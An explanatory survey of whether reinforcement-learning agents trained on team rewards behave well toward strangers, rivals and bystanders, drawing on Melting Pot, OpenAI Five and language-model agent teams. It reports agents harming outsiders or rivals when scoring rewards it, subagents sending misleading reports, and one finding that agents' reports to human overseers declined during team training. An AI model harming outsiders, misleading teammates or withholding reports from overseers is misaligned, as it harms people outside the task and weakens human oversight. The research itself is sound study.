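# Whether agents trained on team rewards behave well toward outsiders and humans

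## What is a team reward, and who counts as an outsider?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward it can expect. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward may depend on the actions of all of them. Engineers have used this method to train teams for video games and, more recently, groups of language models that divide research or programming work among themselves.

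Many of these teams learn from a team reward, a training signal that developers compute from the whole team's result and give to every member. This signal favours agents that help their teammates. Once in use, however, the agents also meet outsiders, meaning anyone they affect who was not on their team in training. Outsiders can be partners, competitors, bystanders or ordinary people. Whether cooperation learned inside the team carries over to them is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the type of outsider and the kind of good behaviour.

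### Individual, team and opposed rewards

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive problem, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In the remaining problems, called mixed-motive, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

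The same physical situation can fall under any of these headings, depending on how the developer rewards the agents. For example, two warehouse robots, A and B, might work in one narrow aisle. Each can drop its pallets in the aisle, which is quick, or carry them to a bay at the end, which keeps the way open for the other robot. They earn points for deliveries as shown in the table below. The team reward is the average of the two scores, and the opposed reward is a robot's own score minus the other's.

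| What the robots do | Own points (A, B) | Team reward (each) | Opposed reward (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the bay | 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 |
| A blocks the aisle, B uses the bay | 6, 1 | 3.5 | +5, −5 |
| A uses the bay, B blocks the aisle | 1, 6 | 3.5 | −5, +5 |
| Both block the aisle | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

If each robot learns from its own points, blocking earns more points whatever the other robot does. A robot that blocks gets 6 points instead of 4 beside a considerate partner, and 2 instead of 1 beside a blocker. So both block, and each gets 2 points instead of the 4 it would get if both were considerate. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which announced a DeepMind test suite for multi-agent learning, gives the example of self-driving cars, which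 each have an incentive to carry their own passenger as fast as possible but together cause congestion that slows everybody.

The team reward removes the dilemma between A and B. If B is considerate, A now gets 4 for using the bay and 3.5 for blocking. If B blocks, A gets 3.5 for using the bay and 2 for blocking. Under the opposed reward, blocking again gives A the higher reward. A can also gain by harming B even when it harms itself, since an action that took one point from A and three from B would raise A's reward by two.

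Developers can also share rewards in part. The usual formula is

r_i' = (1 − τ) · r_i + τ · (team average),

where r_i is what agent i earned by itself, r_i' is what it finally receives, and τ runs from 0 (every agent for itself) to 1 (a full team reward). In the warehouse, blocking beside a considerate partner then yields 6 − 2.5τ, against 4 for using the bay. Beside a blocker, the bay yields 1 + 2.5τ, against 2 for blocking. Below τ = 0.4, therefore, sharing changes nothing and blocking is still the better choice in every case. Between 0.4 and 0.8 each robot does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Only above 0.8 is the bay the better choice regardless. And the average covers team members alone, so a third robot belonging to another firm has no weight in it at any value of τ.

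OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, used this formula. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they call τ "team spirit". Dota 2 is played by two teams of five characters, called heroes. Some events, such as gaining gold or dying (a penalty of 1), affected only one hero's reward. Others, such as winning, rewarded the whole team. With team spirit at 0, each hero received only its own reward, and at 1 the five split all rewards equally.

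OpenAI Five began with team spirit at 0.3 and later raised it to 1.0, although full sharing was the goal from the start. Starting lower reduced noise in the reward. When a hero's reward also depends on the actions of four others, the learning algorithm has trouble picking out the effect of the hero's own. In short comparison runs, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest learning at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1.0 would be best late in training, though a second full training run reached the champion-beating level of skill with team spirit still at 0.8.

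They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which made the two teams' interests exactly opposed. So in training, every other player was either a teammate whose success the hero shared or an enemy whose success lowered its reward.

### Self-play and cross-play

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, which means playing with copies of itself. Five copies of one network, with the same parameters, controlled a team's five heroes. In 80% of games, the opposing team also used the newest version. In the rest, it used an older one, because an agent trained only against its latest version can forget how to handle other strategies.

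Self-play is convenient because it needs no human players and the opposition improves along with the agent. In cooperative tasks, however, it means the partner always acts as the agent would in its place. Du and colleagues point out that, from any one agent's position, the other agents are part of the environment. A new partner is therefore a new environment, even if the map, rules and goal stay the same. Leibo and colleagues call this social-environment variation and compare it with physical variation, such as changes in weather or lighting. They judged it at least as important and, in 2021, much less studied.

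Cross-play is the simplest test of whether agents can coordinate with partners they didn't train with. Researchers train two agents in separate runs, pair them, and compare their joint score with the score each gets when paired with a copy of itself. The two runs may use the same task and algorithm and differ only in their random starting points. If the score is much lower in cross-play, part of the agents' original skill consisted of conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work only if all partners use the same ones.

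### How developers train teams of language models

A language-model agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor. In a typical team, a lead agent splits the task and subagents carry out the parts. The team often receives a single score, based for example on whether the final answer is correct. An agent that helped and an agent that got in the way receive the same score, so the developer has to work out whose actions earned it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

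*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three responses: training only the lead agent, estimating each agent's contribution, and giving every agent the same reward.

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained only the lead agent. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier stages of the model, and the training process treats their output as something the lead observes, like a search result. The team's stated reasons for not training the subagents are that doing so is unstable and that credit is hard to assign, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. The lead's reward depends on the quality of the result and includes two bonuses that shrink to zero during training. One rewards the lead for launching subagents, because it otherwise tends to work alone. The other rewards it for subtasks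 that the subagents complete, because a lead rewarded only for launching subagents can launch many without dividing the work sensibly.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, estimate credit separately for each subagent's report. Their method, LEAD-RL, starts from the team's advantage, which measures how far one attempt at a question scored above or below other attempts at it. The lead receives this advantage unchanged. For the subagents, a second language model reads each report and labels it helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can be rewarded when the team succeeds but is not penalized when the team fails. A harmful report can only be penalized, and a neutral one receives the team's advantage unchanged.

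Avalon-M1 uses one reward for all its agents, so every piece of text that any of them writes in an attempt receives the same collective signal.

The three approaches can be compared directly because Wu and colleagues ran them all from the same starting model and on the same data. The figures below are for BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
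|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| One reward for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Credit for each report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

When all the agents shared one reward, the subagents' reports became less useful than they had been before this training. This would be expected if misleading reports were rewarded whenever the rest of the team still reached the right answer. However, the differences in accuracy are small and come from a single benchmark. Zarov and colleagues did obtain gains from a shared reward, using 16 attempts per task where Wu and colleagues used four. They also cite earlier work on the video game StarCraft, in which agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as those trained with methods built to separate individual contributions. A shared reward seems to be a noisy training signal that can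 still work with enough data. In the table, "harmful" means misleading to the team, so an accurate report could count as helpful even if the subagent harmed an outsider to get it.

Some developers reward collaboration itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a team mode whose reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating to and communicating with other agents, and a penalty for slowness. In preliminary results comparing the best team and single-agent configurations found, teams did better at every time limit on two programming benchmarks. On one of them, ProgramBench, 30.0% of the teams' attempts reached a near-perfect score within eight hours, compared with 20.4% of a single agent's.

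These differences matter for any claim about what team reward does. Only Avalon-M1 meets the strict definition, because every member receives the team's result unaltered. Kimi K2.5's subagents learn nothing from that result, and LEAD-RL's receive a filtered version. The systems differ less in how familiar the partners are. Avalon-M1 and LEAD-RL each use a single set of model weights for all the roles, which makes the training a form of self-play, and Kimi K2.5's lead trains with earlier versions of its own model. The reward terms in all four systems concern the result, speed, tool handling and the use of teammates. Effects on anyone else count only where a task's score happens to include them.

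### Four outsiders and three standards

In theory, the easiest outsider to deal with is a stranger with the same goal. Suppose the warehouse buys a robot from another manufacturer. It has the same parcels to deliver, but it passes oncoming traffic on the left, while A passes on the right. Nobody gains from a collision, so the only problem is coordination.

Some outsiders have interests that conflict with the team's. A robot from a rival firm that uses the same aisle earns its own points, so A and the rival face the full dilemma that team reward had removed between A and B. Du and colleagues make a similar distinction within research on unfamiliar partners, between strangers who agree on the goal and strangers who may not.

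Outsiders also include third parties, who have no part in the task. The cleaner who needs to get through the aisle, for example, makes no deliveries and scores no points. For a team of language models doing research, a third party might be the owner of a small website that the subagents flood with requests.

A human can be a partner, rival or bystander to these agents, and evidence about one role is easy to mistake for evidence about another. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That is strong evidence of how it handled unfamiliar people as opponents, but it has no bearing on how the same agents would treat a human teammate.

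At a minimum, behaving well toward all these parties means coordinating with a willing partner. An agent that fails to do this wastes its own effort and its partner's, even though neither has taken advantage of the other. Cross-play scores measure how well agents coordinate fairly directly.

Where interests conflict, the standard is to cooperate fairly without being exploited. Du and colleagues describe this as reciprocal cooperation with like-minded partners and robustness against those who try to exploit it. A robot can fail this standard by being exploited or by exploiting others. If it always uses the bay while its rival always blocks, it earns 1 point and the rival earns 6. If it blocks a considerate rival, it earns the 6 points itself, and a tester who looked only at its own score would rate it highly. Leibo and colleagues designed their test suite partly to answer the question "what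 if everyone behaved like that?", which is a useful check here because two robots that block each other earn only 2 points each.

The remaining standard is that agents don't harm people outside the task. This is the hardest standard to measure in a game, because those people have no score in it and the tester has to decide in advance whose losses to record. For example, two robots may coordinate smoothly and share the gains evenly, but they fail this standard if they keep their aisle clear by stacking pallets against a neighbour's fire door.

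## What does a team reward teach an agent, and what does it leave out?

A team reward teaches an agent to accept a loss when its teammates gain more than it gives up. It does not teach the agent when to stop, and it puts no value on anyone outside the team.

### How sharing makes cooperation pay

Subtracting one point from every payoff in the warehouse example gives a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In it, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table applies the sharing formula, with its parameter τ, to one player.

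| What the players do | Own payoff | Average payoff | Reward after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 5 − 2.5τ |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5τ |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As in the warehouse, cooperation is the better reply to a defector once τ passes 0.4, and to a cooperator as well once τ passes 0.8.

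The two thresholds correspond to two reasons for defecting, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) calls greed and fear. In this game, greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, which is worth 2 extra points, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited, which is worth 1 point. Because greed is the larger temptation, removing it takes more sharing.

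In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate such thresholds for many games. They express each threshold as the share of its own reward that a player keeps, which for two players is 1 − τ/2, so a τ of 0.8 means keeping 60%. They prove that enough sharing resolves any dilemma in which each act of cooperation raises the group's total, because players who split everything equally can gain only when the total rises. Larger groups may need to share more. In one of their games, a cooperator forgoes 1 point to give 3 points to others. With two players, each gains by cooperating if they keep less than 75% of their own rewards. With three, they must keep less than 60% if the gift is split between the other two. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps.

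### Cooperation without conditions

Suppose developers train an agent on a full team reward and then pair it with a selfish stranger who always defects. If the agent keeps acting as it did in training, it earns 0 each round and the stranger earns 5, so after ten rounds the stranger has 50 points and the agent has none.

A conditional cooperator would lose much less. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The same stranger exploits it only once, because it defects from then on. After ten rounds, tit-for-tat has 9 points and the stranger has 14. Among cooperative teammates, tit-for-tat never defects, so it behaves the same way as an agent that cooperates unconditionally and earns the same reward.

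So training gives the agent no reason to cooperate only when its teammates do, and if anything gives it a reason to cooperate regardless. Teammates will sometimes defect while they are still trying out actions. At τ = 1, an agent that cooperates anyway receives 2.5, while one that defects in return receives 1. Retaliation is normally worthwhile because it deters the next defection, but a teammate with the same reward needs no deterrent because defecting already lowers its own reward.

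Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argues more broadly against training purely prosocial agents, which always cooperate. Once in use, agents will meet uncooperative people and agents from careless or malicious developers. If they saw only cooperation in training, their developers can't guarantee how they will respond to defection. The 50–0 result is therefore only one possibility. The agent might also freeze, or respond in a way that harms both sides. In Baker's experiments, reciprocity never emerged when agents shared reward equally and had no uncertainty about it.

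This is a serious objection to training on a team reward alone, but it depends largely on the training partners being too alike. Baker points out that an agent trained against an equal mix of constant defectors and tit-for-tat players would learn to follow its opponent's lead. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that training against diverse co-players was enough to make agents adapt to whichever one they faced, and that this adaptation led them towards cooperation.

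Agents can also learn conditional cooperation without a shared reward. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees only its own reward. It predicts how the other player will respond to each of its possible actions, then estimates what the result is worth to that player by swapping the two roles in its own value estimates. Adding this estimate to its own value produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The agent switches between the two policies depending on how the other player behaves. One such agent could bring ordinary learners to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. So far the method covers only two players, who must have the same actions and face the same kind of game.

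### Harm by indifference

A selfish stranger at least takes part in the game. Third parties may have no move to make and no way to hit back.

Suppose a team can choose between two plans. Plan A earns the team 8 points and doesn't affect outsiders. Plan B earns the team 10 points but leaves outsiders 30 points worse off. The total for everyone is 8 under A and −20 under B, but training favours B because the team reward includes only the team's own points. The agents aren't drawn to the harm itself. If a plan C earned the same 10 points as B and hurt nobody, they would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

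*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a general problem with narrow objectives. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to anything else, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. Developers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage.

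An agent that works alone and keeps the 10 points for itself would also choose plan B, so this gap is not unique to team reward. Team reward partly narrows it, because losses to teammates now count. But team reward can also make a harmful plan easier to carry out. Suppose B needs two agents and gives one of them 14 points while the other loses 4, whereas A gives them 4 each. Under individual rewards, the agent that would lose points would refuse to take part, and B would fail. Under a team reward, each agent receives 5 for B and 4 for A, so both take part in B. Willingness to sacrifice for teammates is useful in most tasks, but here it removes an obstacle to harming outsiders.

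The obvious remedy is to add outsiders' welfare to the reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) does this with "caring coefficients", numbers that set how much weight an agent gives to itself and to others. If the coefficient for others is zero, the agent ignores its effect on them. One of the paper's examples is a worker that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for the whole shift, long after finishing with it. Nobody else can use the tool, and the worker loses nothing by keeping it.

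A small weight on outsiders' losses would change the choice between A and B. If the team's reward falls by 0.1 for each point outsiders lose, B is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and A wins. Any weight above 1/15 has the same effect. Finding out that outsiders lose 30 is harder. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a set of estimates of how much others would value each outcome, and a probability for each estimate. They can then reward the agent for the average result or for the worst one. With the average, modest gains to many outsiders can offset a severe loss to one. In either case, anyone the estimates omit has a weight of zero.

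### When harming a rival pays

Some rewards give outsiders a negative weight instead of ignoring them. Suppose a team can spend 1 point to make a rival group lose 5. Under a plain team reward, the team loses 1. If developers instead give the two teams opposed rewards, with each scored on its own points minus the other's, the same act changes the team's reward by −1 + 5 = +4.

The table compares the two kinds of harm under different weights. The by-product column gives the benefit of choosing plan B over plan A (2 more points for the team and 30 fewer for outsiders). The other column gives the benefit of attacking the rival.

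| Weight on outsiders' points | Harm as a by-product | Harm at the team's expense |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 (some concern) | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 (plain team reward) | +2 | −1 |
| −1 (own points minus rivals' points) | +32 | +4 |

This suggests that a test could tell indifference from hostility by reducing the team's reward when an agent harms outsiders. An indifferent agent stops when the reduction exceeds what its team gains from the harm, while a hostile one continues despite the net loss.

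Berner and colleagues used negative weights when they trained OpenAI Five with opposed rewards. If one hero gave up 1 point of reward to reduce one enemy hero's reward by 5, its team's total reward would rise by 4. This scoring is appropriate in a game where only one side can win, but it becomes a problem if developers use it for groups that could have prospered together.

Rankings can create a similar incentive. Caspar Oesterheld, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, imagines a tournament in which players can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. They have a reason to do this if prizes depend on rank, but not if prizes depend on points earned. With prizes based on rank, they would even give up a few of their own points to do it. The incentive usually weakens as the number of competitors grows, since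 a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. The same is true of a team scored against the average of its rivals. Giving up 1 point to make one of four rival teams lose 5 raises the team's relative score by 0.25, but with ten rivals it lowers that score by 0.5. Oesterheld's solution is to split the competitors into two pools, have each play only against the other pool, and rank them only within their own, so that nobody gains rank by harming an opponent.

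In all these cases, the agent harms others because the scoring rewards it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that where harming rivals reliably raises an agent's score, training could instil harm as a goal in itself. The agent might then harm others even where doing so brings no reward. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, including those of one particular group. They see a possible parallel in human hostility to out-groups, for which proposed explanations include competition between groups and kin selection (the evolutionary advantage of favouring relatives). These are hypotheses about AI training, and they do not test them. They also allow that spite could arise from a failure to generalize correctly, even if training never rewarded it.

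### Practice in helping

Plan B assumes that outsiders were present in training and that their losses didn't count. Under those conditions, the training signal pushes the agent towards harming outsiders whenever that benefits the team. Often, however, no outsider appears in training, so the reward doesn't determine how the agent treats them. A warehouse robot might learn to make way for every robot, or only for robots with its own company's markings. If every robot it meets in training has those markings, both policies produce the same behavior there and earn the same reward. Which one the robot learns depends on other things, such as the design of its network and what it had learned before.

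Despite this uncertainty, there is good reason to think that agents trained on team rewards will often treat outsiders well. Helping a stranger takes much the same skills as helping a teammate, such as noticing what someone lacks, passing on useful information and doing work that benefits somebody else. Team rewards give agents practice in all of these, whereas individual rewards can train agents to stop doing them.

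In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared shared and individual rewards. They gave each of four copies of a small language model a private number, which it could send to its teammates. The team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, and by the end of training about 80% of them used a simple routine in which each agent sent its number to everyone once. Agents rewarded only when their own submitted list was correct could also send messages, but they succeeded just 13% of the time. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sharing their own, and many eventually sent nothing.

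In a second task, where agents searched for the exit of a maze, individual reward worked about as well as team reward. Any agent could reach the exit by itself, so a teammate's reports helped it earn its own reward. Team reward therefore had an advantage when an agent had nothing to gain from sharing. Someone who could help a stranger is usually in that position, so the result is encouraging for outsiders.

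The sharing habit also persisted under some changes. The agents received random names in each attempt, so they could not build routines around a particular teammate. When Jha and colleagues enlarged the number-sharing teams, the shared-reward agents kept their advantage with up to twelve members, although every method struggled with sixteen. But the new members were copies of the same model with the same goal. The experiment had only one training run per condition, and it did not include a stranger with different habits or a rival, who might easily exploit an agent that sends its private information to everyone.

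### The overfitting objection

Hughes and colleagues are less hopeful. They didn't train their own agents on a group reward because, they write, such agents are "by definition overfitting to the outcomes of their co-players". Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Here, an agent's reward depends on what its particular teammates achieve, so it learns what works with them. They conclude that group reward does not generalize easily to large, complicated settings that mix cooperation and competition.

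They connect this with the problem of spurious reward. Suppose one agent cleans a river that everybody's harvest depends on while another does nothing. Both receive the same reward, so doing nothing looks successful. This arrangement may suit the original team, but if the idle agent later meets a partner who also expects somebody else to clean, the harvest fails.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related pattern in populations whose members all have the same preferences about sharing. Some agents kept doing the communal work regardless of who else was in the group. McKee and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn a general policy, and they also trained mixed populations, in which agents differed in how much they cared about others' rewards. This variety seems to make agents more adaptable,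 but it doesn't always raise the group's score. In a game about cleaning a river, the best type of mixed population earned 1,939 points on average, compared with 564 for the best uniform type. In a harvesting game, the uniform altruists did better, with 1,553 points to 1,168.

"By definition" is too strong. Agents with individual rewards also adapt to their training partners, because those partners' actions affect their rewards. An agent trained on a team reward could also learn a general policy if its teammates varied enough. The objection is strongest when developers combine a shared reward with a small, fixed set of partners, especially in self-play.

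### Three hypotheses about outsiders

These arguments suggest three things an agent might learn from a team reward. It might learn to be helpful in general, and treat a stranger's success as worth promoting too. It might learn habits that suit its training partners, such as always choosing one particular lever out of several identical ones because its partner does. Or it might learn to help whoever looks like a teammate, based on cues such as a name, a uniform or the message "we are on the same team".

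All three hypotheses predict good behaviour with the original team. A tester can tell them apart by varying a stranger's label and behaviour independently, in situations where the agent must give something up to help.

| Stranger | General helpfulness | Habits fitted to partners | Help for apparent teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate's label, familiar behaviour | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Teammate's label, unfamiliar behaviour | Helps | Coordination fails | Tries to help |
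| Rival's label, familiar behaviour | Helps | Helps | Withholds help |
| Rival's label, unfamiliar behaviour | Helps | Coordination fails | Withholds help |

The most informative comparison changes only the stranger's team label. If the agent stops helping a stranger who acts exactly like a teammate but has a rival's name, it is relying on signs of membership. If the label makes no difference but an unfamiliar way of working ruins the result, habits are the better explanation. Steady help across all four rows, at some disadvantage to the agent's own team, would support general helpfulness as the explanation.

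Tests need cases where helping an outsider lowers the team's reward, because an agent may otherwise help simply because its team benefits. Testers also need to distinguish unwillingness from inability, since an agent with general goodwill may still fail to understand a stranger's signals. They can check this by teaching the agent the stranger's conventions and seeing whether it then helps.

Real agents may combine these patterns. In the language-model teams of Zarov and colleagues, for example, offers of help to teammates became far more common during training and reports to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios, but spending against a rival team also fell. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about loyalty, rivalry and fairness before they receive any team reward. Measuring the reward's effect therefore requires comparing the same model before and after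 team training, and comparing it with a matching model trained on individual rewards.

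## Do agents trained on team reward cope with strangers in social dilemmas?

The most direct evidence comes from Melting Pot, DeepMind's 2021 test suite. Leibo and colleagues trained the same learning algorithms separately on individual reward and on team reward, then placed the agents among strangers. The agents trained on team reward usually scored lower, but for several reasons, and the strangers were often better off with them.

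### How Melting Pot builds a test

Each test starts from a small video game, which Leibo and colleagues call a substrate. Developers can train agents in it for as long as they like and by any method. These agents are the focal population. In the test, bots that the focal agents have never met, called the background population, fill some of the places in the game. The map and rules stay as they were in training, so only the bots are new. The focal agents can't train any further, and the score is the average number of points each of them earns, leaving out the bots' points.

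Leibo and colleagues trained the bots on special rewards to give them particular habits. Where one reward was not enough, they joined several learned behaviours with a short script. One of their bots, for example, cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar arrivals. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in with them. In one game, sixteen players grow berries, which ripen faster when most of the bushes are the same colour. In one visitor test, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that always plant green. If the visitors keep planting red, everybody harvests less, so they do best to plant green too. A developer needs to know about both modes. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving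 cars, which can't tell in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

Another test fills every place in the game with copies of one focal agent, so there are no strangers. It exposes agents that can do only one job and rely on others for the rest.

### Individual and team reward compared

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on 21 games. Their "prosocial" agents received a team reward, the average of all the players' points. They left these agents out of purely competitive games, where that average is always zero.

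The table gives points per focal agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 4 points each, a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does.

| Game | Company | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | One agent visits seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
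| | Six agents host two cooperators | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| | Six agents host two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Stag hunt | Training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| | One agent visits seven stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 |
| | One agent visits seven hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Open orchard | Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | Fourteen agents host two raiders | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | Ten agents host six raiders | 15.9 | 13.4 |
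| River cleaning | Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| | Four agents host three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| | Three agents visit four constant cleaners | 280.5 | 354.5 |

Agents trained on team reward did best in the river game, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water. Agents trained on individual reward never learned to do this among themselves and earned nothing. Team reward also helped in the orchard until the raiders became numerous, and in the prisoner's dilemma when the agents hosted a few cooperators. Agents trained on team reward did worst in visitor mode, where one agent faced a population of strangers.

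Across the whole suite, Leibo and colleagues found that maximizing collective reward often produced policies that were less robust to new social situations. They suggest that poor credit assignment leaves some agents "lazy", living off the others' work, and that agents that meet only cooperation in training don't learn how to deal with defectors.

The 2021 figures come from a single training run per game for each version of each algorithm. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with three runs each, on a suite that had grown to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Agents trained on team reward again did worse overall, but they did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where they had mostly trailed before. Several things had changed, including the strangers and the way two of the algorithms scaled their rewards, so it isn't clear why these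 results differed. The overall ranking seems fairly reliable, but the result for any one game could easily change.

### Raiders in the orchard

The orchard game, Commons Harvest: Open, shows how strangers can undo cooperation. Sixteen players earn 1 point for each apple they pick. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain nearby. It is 2.5% per step with three or more, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one, and zero with none, so whoever takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

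Agents trained on individual reward take that apple, because otherwise another agent will. All the patches soon die, and each agent ends with about 16 points. Agents trained on team reward leave enough apples for the patches to recover and earn about 66 points each.

When two bots join fourteen of these careful agents, the bots strip patches bare, taking even the apples that the focal agents leave as seed, so the patches don't grow back. The bots also often fire a beam that can knock other players out of the game. The focal agents' score falls to 24.5. With six bots it falls to 13.4, slightly less than agents trained on individual reward earn in the same test.

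Leibo and colleagues describe the solution as harvesting sustainably while firing at raiders that come too close to a patch. Agents trained on team reward had little reason to learn to fire at raiders, because every other player in training was a teammate whose apples also counted towards their own reward.

The raiders exploit the other agents in the ordinary sense, since they eat what those agents saved. It is also fairly certain that the raiders caused the loss, because the score stayed at 65.9 when copies of one team-trained agent filled all sixteen places, which shows that the agents did not depend on particular teammates. The agents trained on individual reward were robust in that their results barely changed from one test to the next, but they had already ruined the orchard by themselves.

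### Exploited, uncoordinated or simply outscored

In the river game, much of what looks like exploitation probably comes from a division of labour that fails when the mix of agents changes. The team-trained agents' score fell from 188.6 to 28.4 when three free riders joined, but it was even lower, at 13.5, when copies of one agent filled all seven places and there were no strangers. The agents had apparently divided the work, with some cleaning while others ate, so seven copies of an eater clean nothing and seven copies of a cleaner eat very little. The test with free riders has the same problem because it draws its four focal agents at random from the seven that trained together. If only two of the seven were cleaners, for instance, a draw would miss both (5/7)⁴ of the time, or about 26%.

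In the stag hunt, the main problem was coordination. The agent that visited seven hare hunters earned only 3.7 points, probably because it kept hunting stag with partners who never joined in. Leibo and colleagues describe agents like this as exploitable by defectors. The hare hunters did gain one advantage from its mistake, because the player with the lower payoff leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps. But a hare hunter gets 2 points from the encounter whatever the visitor does, so those points don't come at the visitor's expense.

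Scores were most misleading in the prisoner's dilemma, where the lower-scoring agent behaved better by the standard of fair cooperation. Among seven cooperators, the agent trained on team reward earned 6.0 points, while the agent trained on individual reward earned 21.3. The team-reward agent scored less even though almost nobody defected against it. The other agent scored more because it could take advantage of the cooperators, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a rational visitor's objective in this test.

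This still doesn't explain why the agent earned only 6.0 points, compared with 18.6 with its training partners. One possible cause is the rule for ties. When two players get equal payoffs, the one who started the encounter stays in the game and the other leaves for 200 steps. Under a team reward it makes no difference which player stays, so the agent had no reason to learn to start encounters itself.

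Another test placed agents among bots that cooperate until partners have defected against them twice, then defect against everyone. Agents trained on individual reward earned 33.3 points, compared with 10.1 for those trained on team reward. The individual-reward agents had learned to defect in training, and they probably earned most of their points before the bots' retaliation spread. An agent like this can destroy a group's cooperation and still get the higher score.

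In other games, agents trained on team reward had learned the game less well before they met any strangers, so strangers did not cause their low scores. One version of the orchard has rooms that a single player can guard. With their own training partners, agents trained on individual reward earned 99.4 points each there, while agents trained on team reward earned 26.1. A player who controls a room has a selfish reason to spare its last apples, because nobody else can take them. Under team reward, players have less reason to guard a room, because an apple counts the same whoever eats it.

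Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' rewards, excluding tests in which focal agents were the majority. On average, the bots earned more when playing with agents trained on team reward. The exceptions were chemistry and cooking games, in which those agents had not learned the task and so made poor partners. In Chicken, a game in which the worst result comes when both players are aggressive, the bots earned far more with agents trained on team reward. Their earnings were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a cooperator to exploit.

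"Less robust" therefore covers agents that strangers exploited, agents that failed to coordinate, agents that had learned badly from the start, and agents that declined to exploit others. In the last case, only the focal agents' own interests suffer. Melting Pot's averages hide these differences. They can also mislead because they put each result on a scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Agapiou and colleagues warn that in a game called Coins, a random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked competent, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking tests, the random agent came first because it stayed out of the bots' way.

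### The 2023 contest

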